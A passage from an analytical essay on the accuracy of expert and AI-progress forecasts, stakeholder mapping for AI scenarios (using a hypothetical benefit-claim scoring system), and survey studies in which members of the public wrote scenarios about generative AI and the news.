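In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) used two large Delphi surveys about technology (Germany 1993 and Austria 1998) to ask whether foresight exercises should rely on top specialists or a broader group.

Seven panels with a total of 128 experts prepared the Austrian survey, according to ITAS (2003), a technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe. The organisers approached 3,748 people, of whom 1,638 answered the first round and 1,127 the second. *The decision Delphi as a tool of technology policy* (2001) describes the approach as relying on the people who develop the technologies, which also helps to coordinate their expectations. The survey therefore drew on many people with a stake in the answers.

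Tichy concluded that letting participants rate their own expertise is a reasonable way to find experts. But those who gave themselves the top rating tended to be too optimistic, because they were involved in the technology and underestimated how hard it would be to realise and spread. They were most optimistic about whether an innovation would come about, how novel it was and the prospects of leading its commercial exploitation.

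The Austrian exercise had a standard horizon of 15 years, according to ITAS's *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003), and Tichy was writing four years after it ended, so he could not yet have compared its answers with events. For that survey, the optimism bias must therefore be a difference between groups of experts, and the most optimistic group could in principle have been right. Tichy recommends mixing people with different levels of expertise, kinds of knowledge and employers, and he prefers Delphi surveys to small panels of specialists. People who rate themselves as top experts are the most likely to be invited to a small panel.

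In *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) compared a foresight study of the medical device industry with what had happened five years later. They found false positives, which were developments the experts expected that did not happen, and false negatives, which were developments the experts missed. They attribute these errors to cognitive and motivational biases, which they trace to the experts' inability to think consistently about functions instead of particular devices.

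A hypothetical specialist in blood sugar meters will think of better meters. Someone who thinks about the function, keeping a patient's blood sugar in a safe range, might also think of a drug that makes the meter unnecessary. One exercise in one industry can't show how common such errors are. False negatives are more worrying for scenario writers than false positives, because a team can drop a scenario that looks silly but can't add one that nobody has thought of.

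In the largest test, which covered politics and economics, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from about 280 experts on the futures of some 60 countries. According to Wright and Goodwin's summary, the experts usually did no better than simple statistical models. When their predictions failed, they rarely questioned their frames. They said instead that the predicted event had almost happened, that it would still happen, or that only their timing was wrong. They were also less likely than non-experts to change their views when faced with contrary evidence.

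These results reflect badly on experts but fairly well on extrapolation. Simple statistical models often do little more than extend a trend or predict no change. If specialists can't beat these models, a panel that extends the trend is using about the best method it could find for that kind of question.

Experts forecast much better when they get quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and when they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, argue that experts judge uncertainty well when they can learn the task from experience and when it resembles their daily work. They add that short-range forecasts with good data and a stable environment need little expert judgement beyond finding the data and choosing a method. Long-range questions do need it, but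 experts have had little chance to practise on them. An AI researcher may be very good at predicting which training run will fail but have no practice at predicting what a parliament will do.

### Forecasts of AI progress

People who forecast AI have often expected too little. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are now known, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

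| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $3.50 from the experts and $4.50 from the superforecasters. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, whereas the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

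The domain experts were the more optimistic group in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Tichy's explanation fits the climate result fairly well, since a hydrogen plant needs a site, finance and customers. A benchmark score needs none of these and counts as soon as a laboratory runs the test. Domain experts may therefore be better at predicting what AI systems will be able to do than how soon schools and companies will depend on them, though four benchmarks and two climate technologies are weak evidence for a general rule.

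A professional stake in AI does not explain all optimism about it, either. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the institute's survey of April and May 2026, in which 57.5% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. The superforecasters, most of whom have no career in AI to protect, were the most optimistic group, at 69.8%.

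Across all 38 tournament questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. It was perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

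Forecasters have come closer over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the best scores of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the median was 20 points too low. The forecasters also underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

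The annual State of AI Report makes predictions for the coming year and later grades them itself. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Because the report chooses both the predictions and the verdicts, its record is difficult to compare with anyone else's.

### AI 2027 against events

AI 2027 has been checked more closely than any other AI scenario, though by the team that wrote it, the AI Futures Project. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. In August 2026 the team raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. A change in method may explain some of the rise, because the team had by then removed its 2025 predictions about benchmarks and some about computing power.

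One of AI 2027's clearer misses was its prediction that the best system would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, by the middle of 2025. The actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, while the scenario had predicted June.

The scenario made a different kind of error about people. It gave the leading American company a lead of three to nine months, and the team now thinks the real gap was zero to two months. In the chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Communist Party consolidates the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority. The team has seen no sign of this, but notes that its members are not China experts. The scenario's largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, though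 the team wonders whether it chose a poor survey to measure that.

Extrapolating computing power could not have answered any of these three questions, because they depend on what competitors, governments and voters do. But three misses are few, and the team predicted some human reactions correctly. For example, it foresaw that the AI agents of 2025 would impress people in demonstrations but prove too unreliable for wide use.

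The team grades and updates its forecast in four steps. It writes a detailed account of the future, waits, checks whether events are roughly following that account or going in an entirely different direction, and then speeds up or slows down the forecast. Even if the check shows a change of direction, the update adjusts only the speed.

In August the team also estimated when what it calls the Automated Coder would arrive. This is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. The team made three estimates, based on the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three independently gave basically the same answer. They are less independent than he suggests, because the same forecasters chose the inputs each time and ran all three through one model.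 The team tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. Ascher's point about forecasters who share outlooks, methods and data seems to apply here too.

The team deserves credit for revising its forecasts, which Tetlock's experts usually failed to do. Its expected dates moved later during 2025, and then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

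### One trend at three speeds

Estimates of how fast AI task length is growing vary, but within a limited range. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This length doubles every 207 days in METR's fit to systems released from 2019 to 2025, and every 89 days in its data since 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a newer estimate of 4.2 months per doubling, for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time.

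To get the growth over two years, divide 730 days by the doubling time and raise 2 to that power. At 207 days there are about 3.5 doublings, and at 89 days about 8.2. Starting from a system that can manage a one-hour task, and counting eight hours as a working day, the three estimates lead to these results:

| Doubling time | Growth over two years | The one-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | about 12-fold | a day and a half of work |
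| 4.2 months | about 52-fold | six and a half days |
| 89 days | about 300-fold | 37 days, or more than seven working weeks |

Anybody planning a budget or a safety test needs to know how wide this range is. But all three rows describe the same development at different speeds. On the slowest trend, AI reaches the seven-week task after about 4.6 years instead of two, and nothing else in the account needs to change. The ministry's four scenarios also differed only in their dates.

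Using another measure does not help. The simplest version of the AI Futures Project's new method takes the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that the speed-up is now 2, that the remainder doubles every 5 months, and that the speed-up will be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

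The starting value is very uncertain. A METR study gave 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With the other two inputs unchanged, the first would move the date to spring 2030 and the second to autumn 2027. Every version ends with the same company in the same position. The team now also states that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecast excludes any deliberate slowdown by a government.

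Expert panels vary the speed in much the same way. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute told panellists that the longest task AI could complete 80% of the time was about 1.5 hours and asked what it would be at the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5. From the survey's launch on 20 April, these answers imply doubling times of about 216 and 209 days, almost exactly METR's older, slower trend. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The medians don't show whether the panellists anchored on the 1.5-hour figure, kept an old growth rate in mind, or had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

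An earlier survey by the same institute asked panellists to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, with no other option. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers criticised the framing of the question. A person who expected fast progress in the laboratory but also expected the public to refuse to use the results would have had trouble answering.

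A large enough difference in speed can become a difference in kind, but only when a scenario includes something besides the trend itself. If a parliament needs three years to pass a law on AI in schools, the law comes in time on the slow trend and far too late on the fast one, and the two resulting countries may look nothing alike. METR's curve doesn't include a parliament, so a panel that discusses only the curve will not think to add one.

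### Accuracy and coverage

A panel's work can be judged on accuracy and coverage. Accuracy is how close its central estimate comes to what happens. Coverage is whether its scenarios include something like what happens, for roughly the right reasons. Shell's 1972 scenarios had rather poor accuracy, because they put the oil disruption more than a year too late, but very good coverage, because one family of them included the disruption and the reasons for it.

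Some steps that make forecasts more accurate also narrow the range of futures they cover. Taking the median made the tournament's forecasts considerably more accurate, but taking a median also removed the court case from the ministry's report. Filtering by probability has a similar effect. If a team writing scenarios in 2022 had kept only developments to which the superforecasters gave at least a 10% chance, it would have dropped three of the four AI results in the table above, including the Olympiad gold, and all of them have since happened. Using the domain experts' figures, it would have dropped only the gold medal.

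A good record on short-range questions does little to help decide whose picture of the distant future to use. In the tournament, the correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Ascher similarly notes that an extrapolation can be accurate in the short term without indicating whether the pattern will change later. A scenario team that recruits only the forecasters with the best recent scores may get the best available estimate for next year and an arbitrary selection of views about 2050.

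Coverage is harder to judge. A team could achieve it by writing down every possibility, as the Centre for Future Generations nearly did with its 512 combinations, but nobody can plan with 512 scenarios. Nobody knows the full range in advance, either. Wright and Goodwin ask how planners whose scenarios put economic growth between −1% and 4% can be sure it will stay within those limits, and they think the same doubt applies to the parts of a scenario that have no numbers. Before the event, a team can at least check whether its scenarios differ in their causes. Afterwards, it can check whether any of them included what turned out to matter.

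How much each test matters depends on the decision. When a ministry orders software licences for next September, extending the trend in the last few years' usage will probably serve it better than consulting a panel of twenty experts. Before it signs a ten-year contract, it needs to consider events that could break the trend, such as a court case.

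## Mapping stakeholders to decide whose futures are asked for

A ministry's panel will probably leave court cases out of its AI scenarios unless a member expects one. The people most likely to expect one, such as parents, benefit claimants and their lawyers, rarely sit on technology panels. A stakeholder map can help a scenario team decide whom else to ask. It is a structured list of who can affect an issue and whom the issue affects, with their power and interests. The result depends a good deal on how the team defines and ranks stakeholders.

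### Who counts as a stakeholder

In *Strategic Management* (1984), R. Edward Freeman defined a stakeholder as any group or individual who "can affect or is affected by" an organisation's achievement of its objectives. This definition includes people who are affected by the organisation's work but have no influence over it. Bryson's *Stakeholder Identification and Analysis Techniques* (2004) compares it with narrower definitions, such as Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann's, which counts only people or small groups with the power to change an organisation's future. Bryson recommends that public bodies start from a broad definition, because democracies are supposed to give weight to the interests of the powerless. He also gives a practical reason, citing Paul Nutt's analysis of 400 strategic decisions, which found that half had failed, largely because decision makers had ignored the interests of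 important stakeholders and the information they held.

Suppose a welfare agency buys an AI system that scores every claim for housing or disability benefit. High-scoring claims go unpaid until a caseworker has investigated them. The agency wants scenarios of what automated screening could lead to by 2036. Under Eden and Ackermann's definition of stakeholders, it would list the minister, the software supplier and the courts, and under Freeman's it would also have to list the claimants and everyone who depends on their income.

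Wright and colleagues recommend naming as many separate stakeholders as possible. Participants usually start with broad groups such as "media", which includes national television, local newspapers and social media platforms, each with its own interests and power. "Claimants" is just as broad. A woman appealing against a stopped payment has little in common with a man who has waited eleven weeks without an explanation, or with a pensioner who never applied because the agency once investigated her neighbour.

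### The power–interest grid

Teams often sort such a list with a power–interest grid. Open University's *Power versus interest* notes that some people call it Mendelow's matrix. Bryson takes his version from Eden and Ackermann, and it works like this:

1. The team tapes four flip chart sheets to a wall to make one large square.
2. It draws one axis for interest and another for power, each running from low to high.
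3. Members write the name of each stakeholder on a separate sticky label.
4. A facilitator collects the labels one person at a time and places each where the group thinks it belongs.
5. The group moves the labels around until everyone accepts their relative positions.
6. It discusses what the positions imply.

Players have both power and interest, and subjects have interest but little power. Context setters have power but little direct interest, and the crowd has little of either. Bryson means interest in the political sense of having something at stake, not mere curiosity. The agency's team might end up with this grid:

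| | Low interest | High interest |
|---|---|---|
| High power | Context setters: finance ministry; administrative court; data protection authority | Players: welfare minister; the agency's fraud department; software supplier |
| Low power | Crowd: claimants waiting without an explanation; people who have stopped applying; claimants' children; landlords | Subjects: caseworkers; an advice charity; claimants who are appealing |

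The finance ministry cares about the total benefit bill and may never have heard of the scoring system. The court could stop the system with one ruling, but only after somebody brings a case. Caseworkers use the system all day but cannot change it.

Wright and colleagues found that participants often confuse power with interest. They assume, for example, that a prime minister is interested in a regional matter when they are busy with the world economy. A team that makes this mistake will list too many players and spend its time discussing people who aren't paying attention.

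The grid usually comes with advice for each group. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* gives a typical version, based on work by Reed and colleagues. It advises managers to cultivate the key players and monitor the context setters in case they become a risk. People with high interest and little influence deserve more power, and may gain influence by forming alliances. There is "only little need to consider" the crowd, except to notice if its status changes.

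### Redrawing the grid by severity

This advice suits a manager who needs support for a decision, but it suits a scenario team poorly because the team needs to hear about causes it doesn't already know. The agency's staff can probably predict what the minister and the supplier will say, but they may not know why a pensioner with a valid claim stays at home.

The team put the man who has waited eleven weeks in the crowd because it has seen no sign of interest from him. He hasn't complained, since he doesn't know that a system scored his claim. By Bryson's definition his interest is high, and a careful team would move him to the subjects. But teams judge interest mostly from letters, appeals and lobbying, which don't come from people who are unaware of the system. Even as a subject, he would have little power, so he would still come after the players.

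The team can replace interest with severity, meaning how much a person stands to lose if the system goes wrong and how hard the loss is to reverse. The same thirteen parties then fall out differently:

| | Mild effect | Severe effect |
|---|---|---|
| High power | Welfare minister; fraud department; software supplier; finance ministry; administrative court; data protection authority | Nobody on the list |
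| Low power | Landlords; advice charity; caseworkers | Claimants waiting without an explanation; people who have stopped applying; claimants' children; claimants who are appealing |

Three of the four parties in the crowd now have the most at stake. The minister might lose her post over a scandal and the supplier might lose its contract, but both could still pay the rent that month. The caseworkers could go in either column, depending on whether the agency plans to replace them.

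The new positions raise questions that the original grid gave nobody a reason to ask:

- What if claimants never learn that a system flagged them? They would not appeal, and the agency might take the small number of appeals as proof that the scores were accurate.
- How many people with a valid claim would rather go without money than risk an investigation?
- Who would notice the harm to children first? It might be a school where pupils arrive without lunch, and the school may have no way of telling the agency.
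- What happens if a caseworker needs one click to accept a score and a page of written reasons to overrule it?

The question about people who stay away changes the scenarios most. On its own, the agency would probably choose the accuracy of the scores and the legality of automated decisions as its two critical uncertainties, and the most hopeful of its four scenarios would have an accurate, lawful system. Suppose that in this scenario 100,000 people are entitled to the benefit, 20,000 of them have stopped applying, and the system wrongly delays 2% of the other 80,000 claims. The agency's records would contain 1,600 mistakes. The 20,000 people who no longer apply would receive nothing and wouldn't appear in the records, and the finance ministry would see a saving. To explore this future, the agency has to treat the number of people who still apply as a separate uncertainty.

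A team can't choose stakeholders by severity alone, because ministers, courts and suppliers cause most of the events in a scenario, and leaving them out would make the stories implausible. The severity ratings are also the team's own guesses until it asks the people concerned. *Stakeholder power analysis* (Mayers, 2005) offers a six-step procedure, developed through work on forestry and land use, for examining both how people affect policies and how policies affect people. Mayers considers it particularly useful for identifying winners and losers.

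### The critical scenario method

Cairns, Śliwa and Wright brought the question of winners and losers into scenario work in their 2010 paper *Problematizing international business futures through a 'critical scenario method'*. They thought business textbooks taught students to see the world from the company's side, and they wanted an exercise that would show other sides. They built it on four questions from the social scientist Bent Flyvbjerg: where are we going, is this desirable, what, if anything, should we do about it, and "who gains and who loses, and by which mechanisms of power"? In their version, "we" includes workers at subcontractors, the families who depend on them, and future generations.

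The group writes four scenarios in the usual way. It then draws a table with the scenarios along the top and every party it can name down the side. In each cell, it notes how that future would affect the party's interests and values and how the party would probably react. Once the table is full, the group compares winners and losers across all four scenarios, asks what power produced each result, and discusses what anyone should do.

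Cairns and colleagues use a textbook case about Vizio, an American company that sells cheap flat-panel televisions. The textbook mentions five groups and describes only one as a loser, the factory workers in high-cost countries who used to make the older type of set. Cairns and colleagues extend the list to twelve, adding groups such as villagers in India and China who burn discarded televisions on open fires to recover the metal. Their four scenarios combine economic growth or stagnation with Western consumers who do or don't care about the environment.

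The villagers lose in both scenarios with green consumers, because regulated plants take over the disposal of old sets. They do well when consumers are rich and indifferent, because there is plenty of scrap, and get by when consumers are poor and indifferent. Vizio, which had only 75 core employees and could move its production easily, would probably do well in all four scenarios.

The verdict on the villagers seems to count only their income. Cairns and colleagues point out that each smashed screen contains four to six pounds of lead, so the futures in which the villagers "do well" are also those in which they breathe in the most lead. Ranking the futures by the villagers' health might reverse the order. The method lets students fill in the table for the villagers, who might have strong views on how to weigh wages against lead exposure.

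For the agency's hopeful scenario, the table would have a row for people who have stopped applying. They lose and the finance ministry gains, through the agency's power to decide which claims to investigate and which figures to publish. The agency could, for example, publish a yearly estimate of how many people with a valid claim don't make one.

Wright and colleagues describe an extension that uses a formal scoring method to work out what each stakeholder would do when pursuing several goals at once. Some eight years after the basic method was published, Cairns and Wright wrote in *Making scenario interventions matter* (about 2018) that it "remains conceptual in nature, with no empirical evidence of its efficacy in practice". They added that people remote from a decision usually remain subjects of the research and do not necessarily take part. An exercise might end with proposed actions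 on their behalf that they never hear about.

Cairns and Wright proposed another version that also asks how powerful parties would respond if a less powerful group acted on its own plans. For example, a government might support such a plan in public and obstruct it in private. This version was also a conceptual model when they published it.

### When stakeholders come in

In the version of intuitive logics that Cairns and colleagues started from, stakeholder analysis is optional. Their critical scenario method makes it compulsory but applies it to four scenarios that the group has already written in full. In the television example, the two axes are set as the state of the economy and the attitudes of Western shoppers before the villagers are considered. The sample list of driving forces included toxic materials and workers in poor countries, but neither became an axis. A villager consulted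 at that stage could say which of the four futures would be worst, but could not suggest one that depended on whether the village got a safe place to melt down scrap.

The method can improve how people read a set of scenarios without making the set more diverse, because people who join after the framing is set react to somebody else's idea of what is uncertain.

*Participatory scenario planning* (i2Insights, 2022) describes a three-phase process in which organisers identify stakeholders in the first phase, while setting the scene. *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning* (Andersen, Hansen and Selin, 2021) reviewed European projects and found that stakeholders had different functions in different phases. They can help identify trends and choose the most important driving forces, and once the scenarios are written they can assess the implications. A team that invites them only for that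 assessment misses contributions that could have changed the scenarios.

A team that brings people in early has to choose whom to invite before it knows much about the issue. Bryson suggests that a small planning group first draw a rough map in private. A larger group then extends it and asks who else should be in the room, and so on until the membership seems right. He admits that there are no firm rules, "let alone good empirical evidence", on how much participation is enough. The welfare agency could show its first map to the advice charity, which would probably recognise the people left waiting without an explanation. The charity is less likely to know those who never applied, since they may not have asked anybody for help. The agency might have to look for them through doctors' surgeries or food banks.

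An early invitation doesn't guarantee that people will speak freely, either. Wright and colleagues note that the basic workshop method does nothing to offset differences in status, and that junior staff may keep unpopular opinions to themselves in front of senior managers. A claimant in a workshop with the officials who decide her claim has even more reason to be careful.

### Asking the public who should act

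Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, had members of the public do part of the mapping. They studied generative AI in the news media. They ranked a list of possible harms, with scores from an earlier study, by a weighted average of severity (40%), plausibility, magnitude and effect on vulnerable groups (20% each). A policy expert on the team then replaced three of the top ten harms with others that seemed easier to address through policy. The final ten included misinformation, addiction and unemployment. For each harm, the team used short scenarios written by GPT-4 and set in the United States five years ahead.

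In the first survey, 40 Americans recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, each read three scenarios. After each one, they named four people or organisations that could prevent the harm it described and said what each should do. This produced about 480 pairs of a stakeholder and an action. The researchers merged similar pairs, dropped those that no policy could carry out, and kept 228, which covered 12 types of stakeholder and 41 types of action. In the second survey, 86 other people rated how much they agreed with a selection of the pairs and how much priority each deserved.

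The two surveys gave a different picture of who should act:

| Stakeholder | Share of all 228 pairs | Share of the five highest priorities for each harm |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
| Schools | 9% | 18% |

People named the government most often, but the actions they proposed for it rarely ranked highest. Bans and strict limits ranked low, which Barnett and colleagues attribute partly to the American setting, where companies largely regulate themselves. Actions by local communities always ranked among the last five, and fact-checking was the most valued action. The second group agreed with most of the proposals, rating them 5.65 out of 7 on average, so the priority ratings are more informative than the agreement scores.

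Only one proposal would require technology companies to get users' consent before training personalisation algorithms on their data, yet it scored 6.24 for agreement and was among the highest priorities for loss of control. If the researchers had kept only the most frequent suggestions, they would have dropped it, much as the ministry's median left out the 5% estimate. Unions and employers came up only in connection with unemployment, which suggests that the list of stakeholders depends heavily on which harms the organisers choose to show people.

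The study is small, and Barnett and colleagues say that their sample doesn't represent any particular population. Participants needed at least 100 earlier submissions on the platform, so they were experienced survey takers. The team made no special effort to reach the people most vulnerable to the harms. They also used a language model to turn the results into one-page summaries for policymakers. One of the researchers checked the summaries, but the team didn't test them with policymakers.

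A bigger limitation for scenario writers is that the survey asked participants who could take action but not who would be harmed, so it covered only the half of Freeman's definition that concerns influence. Like the villagers, the participants also came in late, after the researchers had chosen the harms and GPT-4 had written the futures.

The tidying also removed some detail. Participants had named journalists, editors, legislators and particular companies, but the researchers merged these into broad categories, the opposite of what Wright and colleagues advise. They also left out some suggestions about families and friends, such as encouraging time away from screens and talking about the news together, because no policy could put them into practice. A scenario writer would want to keep these suggestions, since families' responses could shape AI's effect on the news as much as a new law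 could.

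## What members of the public and professionals write when asked for AI scenarios

In the news study by Barnett and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote the futures and members of the public said who should act. Some of the same researchers had earlier asked people to write the futures themselves. Non-experts seldom do this. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review, covers 56 studies that involved participants. In 21 of them, participants only ranked, chose or commented on scenarios, and experts alone had written the scenarios in 19 of those. In another 30 studies, where participants had a larger role, non-experts wrote the scenarios alone in seven and with experts in 13.

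### How a scenario-writing survey works

In a scenario-writing survey, many people each write a short story about the future, and researchers then sort what the stories contain. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, used the method to explore how generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, could harm the news. They worked in six steps:

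1. They recruited 156 people living in the EU through Prolific and paid them £11 each. A third were news consumers. Another third were content creators, who had worked in journalism, marketing or creative writing. The rest were "technology developers", which meant anyone employed in information technology. A trial run had attracted too many people from poorer countries, where £11 buys more, so the team set quotas for countries with low, medium and high salaries.
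2. They explained what generative AI can do, how it is developing and where it fails, for example by getting facts wrong or reproducing biases.
3. They asked for a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead in the writer's own society, in which generative AI creates "risks or negative impacts" for the news. It needed a setting, characters with motives and a plot. People could write in their own language but could not paste text in. The best tenth of the stories, judged on qualities such as creativity and plausibility, earned a £2 bonus.
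4. They asked what could reduce the risks in the story, who should be responsible, and whether a legal duty to label AI-made content would change the story.
5. They screened the stories, first removing 20 that had nothing to do with generative AI or the news. Then they looked for people who had let a chatbot do the writing. The warning signs were a high score from GPTZero (a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text), less than 20 minutes of writing, less than two minutes spent on the instructions, and a close resemblance to ChatGPT's own attempts at the task. Stories with two or more signs went out, 17 in all.
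6. They coded the remaining 119 stories, labelling each passage by the impact it described and grouping the labels into themes. Two researchers coded the same 30 stories separately and reconciled their lists, and one of them coded the rest.

The screening matters because the team wanted human experience. Other studies use language models on purpose. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), for example, uses them to rewrite and evaluate scenarios at scale.

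Paying the writers cost about £1,700, so the method is cheap. People can also write at home, away from any officials whose presence might make them careful in a workshop. But they can't build on one another's ideas, and nobody asks them what would happen next in their scenarios.

Coding the stories into a list of impacts, such as "job loss" and "polarisation", leaves out what led to what. Kieslich and colleagues kept some of this information by recording how each impact came about. In some stories journalism got worse because nobody foresaw the AI's mistakes, in others because newsrooms were competing on cost, and in others because somebody wanted to deceive. A scenario team could write three quite different scenarios from these causes, though all three would be coded as the same impact.

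### What the news stories contained

The team collected the stories in August and early September 2023. The 119 that survived screening came from 35 news consumers, 41 content creators and 43 technology developers, and they contained fifty specific impacts in ten themes. Worries about the quality of the news ran through nearly every story, and job losses and fake news were also very common. Nine of the fifty impacts came up in all three groups, 21 in two groups, and 20 in only one:

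| Who raised it | Impacts |
|---|---|
| All three groups | Job loss; errors; sensationalism; bias or lack of diversity; trouble telling fact from fiction; fake news; political consequences; polarisation; poor media literacy |
| News consumers only | Mental harm; changing job roles; loss of orientation; machine autonomy; copyright; superficial news; ethics; cybersecurity; media fatigue; opinion monopoly; loss of critical engagement |
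| Content creators only | Blurred line between journalism and advertising; AI that nobody can explain; information chaos; dissatisfaction in society |
| Technology developers only | Loss of control over AI; threats to free expression; lack of regulation; loss of journalistic integrity; hacking |

A content creator wrote about Marcos, who thought he could go on working as usual, until nobody called him any more. A news consumer wrote about a character who recognises his own drawing in an image that AI made without his permission. In a developer's story, Artur protests his innocence while the evidence against him looks overwhelming and outrage spreads.

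Kieslich and colleagues found that news consumers wrote most about well-being and trust, content creators about the quality of journalism, and developers about security. They see this as a reason to recruit people in different roles. News consumers were the smallest group and had the least professional connection to the subject, yet they raised 33 of the 50 impacts, while developers raised 30 and content creators 26.

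### Which differences between the groups hold up

The team told participants to write about a main character from their own group, a rule it added after 30 Dutch participants in a trial had trouble imagining characters unlike themselves. The rule probably improved the stories, but it also built a difference between the groups into the results. A story about a news consumer will naturally describe someone who reads, gets upset and stops trusting the news, while a story about a journalist will naturally be about journalism. To separate the writer's view from the character's, the team would have needed half of each group to write about a character from another group.

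Chance is another problem because the groups were small. The published table shows which groups raised an impact but not how many of their stories did. An impact that appears in only one story can come from only one group. If an impact appears in two of the 119 stories, both will come from the same group a third of the time even if the writer's group makes no difference. Some of the 20 impacts in the last three rows of the table are probably there by chance.

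The sorting was also less strict than the table suggests. The table lists hacking as a developers' concern, but the quotation illustrating it, about criminals who hack a radio station, comes from a news consumer. It also lists lack of regulation only under developers, but a content creator wrote the sentence about legislation lagging behind AI.

The study also doesn't really compare professionals in AI with the public. The 43 "developers" worked in information technology, which can mean running an office network, and few of them are likely to have built generative AI. All three groups consisted mostly of outsiders, though two had a relevant occupation. The writers also had similar backgrounds. Of the 119, 106 were white and 84 had a university degree, and the average age in each group was between 30 and 35. Screening removed 17 of the 52 news consumers but only nine of the developers, mostly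 because the consumers strayed from the topic more often.

The harms that all three groups raised are a more reliable finding than the differences between the groups, since the instructions pushed the groups apart. But the briefing had mentioned errors and biases before anyone started writing, and both are among the nine shared impacts. The team also acknowledges that fake news and job losses were already prominent in public debate. The agreement may therefore reflect what everyone had just read more than what each group knew.

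Differences in the proposed remedies are a little more reliable, because the question about them was open-ended and didn't mention a main character. Developers favoured technical fixes and closer work with journalists, while content creators stressed copyright. But each writer was responding to their own story, so the assigned character still had some influence.

The question about labelling looks like a cleaner test, since everybody considered the same law. Among those who answered, 29% of content creators expected labels to make no difference, compared with 18% of developers and 15% of news consumers. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Some people expected readers to get used to labels, as smokers do to the warnings on cigarette packets. Others thought that AI would remain so much cheaper that writers would use it anyway, or that people spreading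 lies would ignore the rule. A scenario in which every article carries a label and nobody looks at it would be worth including in a set, since few legislators would think to write one.

Writers living in Poland, who made up 26 of the 119, connected AI disinformation to Russia's war against Ukraine. Neither the characters nor the briefing explains this national difference. Kieslich and colleagues call it anecdotal, and their sample was too small to compare countries, but it suggests that where people live may affect their scenarios as much as their jobs do.

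Nobody in any group mentioned AI's environmental harm, which experts regularly list. If 3% of such writers would normally mention it, the chance that none of the 119 stories would do so is under 3%, so the omission is probably not due to chance. But the instructions directed everyone towards the news, and writers who thought of environmental harm might have considered it off topic.

### What people expect from chatbots

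Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, removed two limits of the first study by letting people write about good effects as well as harms and by assigning no main character. They recruited 135 Americans through Prolific and asked how personal chatbots could affect users or society in five years. Each participant also explained in at least 50 words why the effects mattered to them. The team removed 15 off-topic stories, then contacted 16 people whose stories GPTZero had flagged as probably machine-written. Of these, 14 withdrew without objecting.

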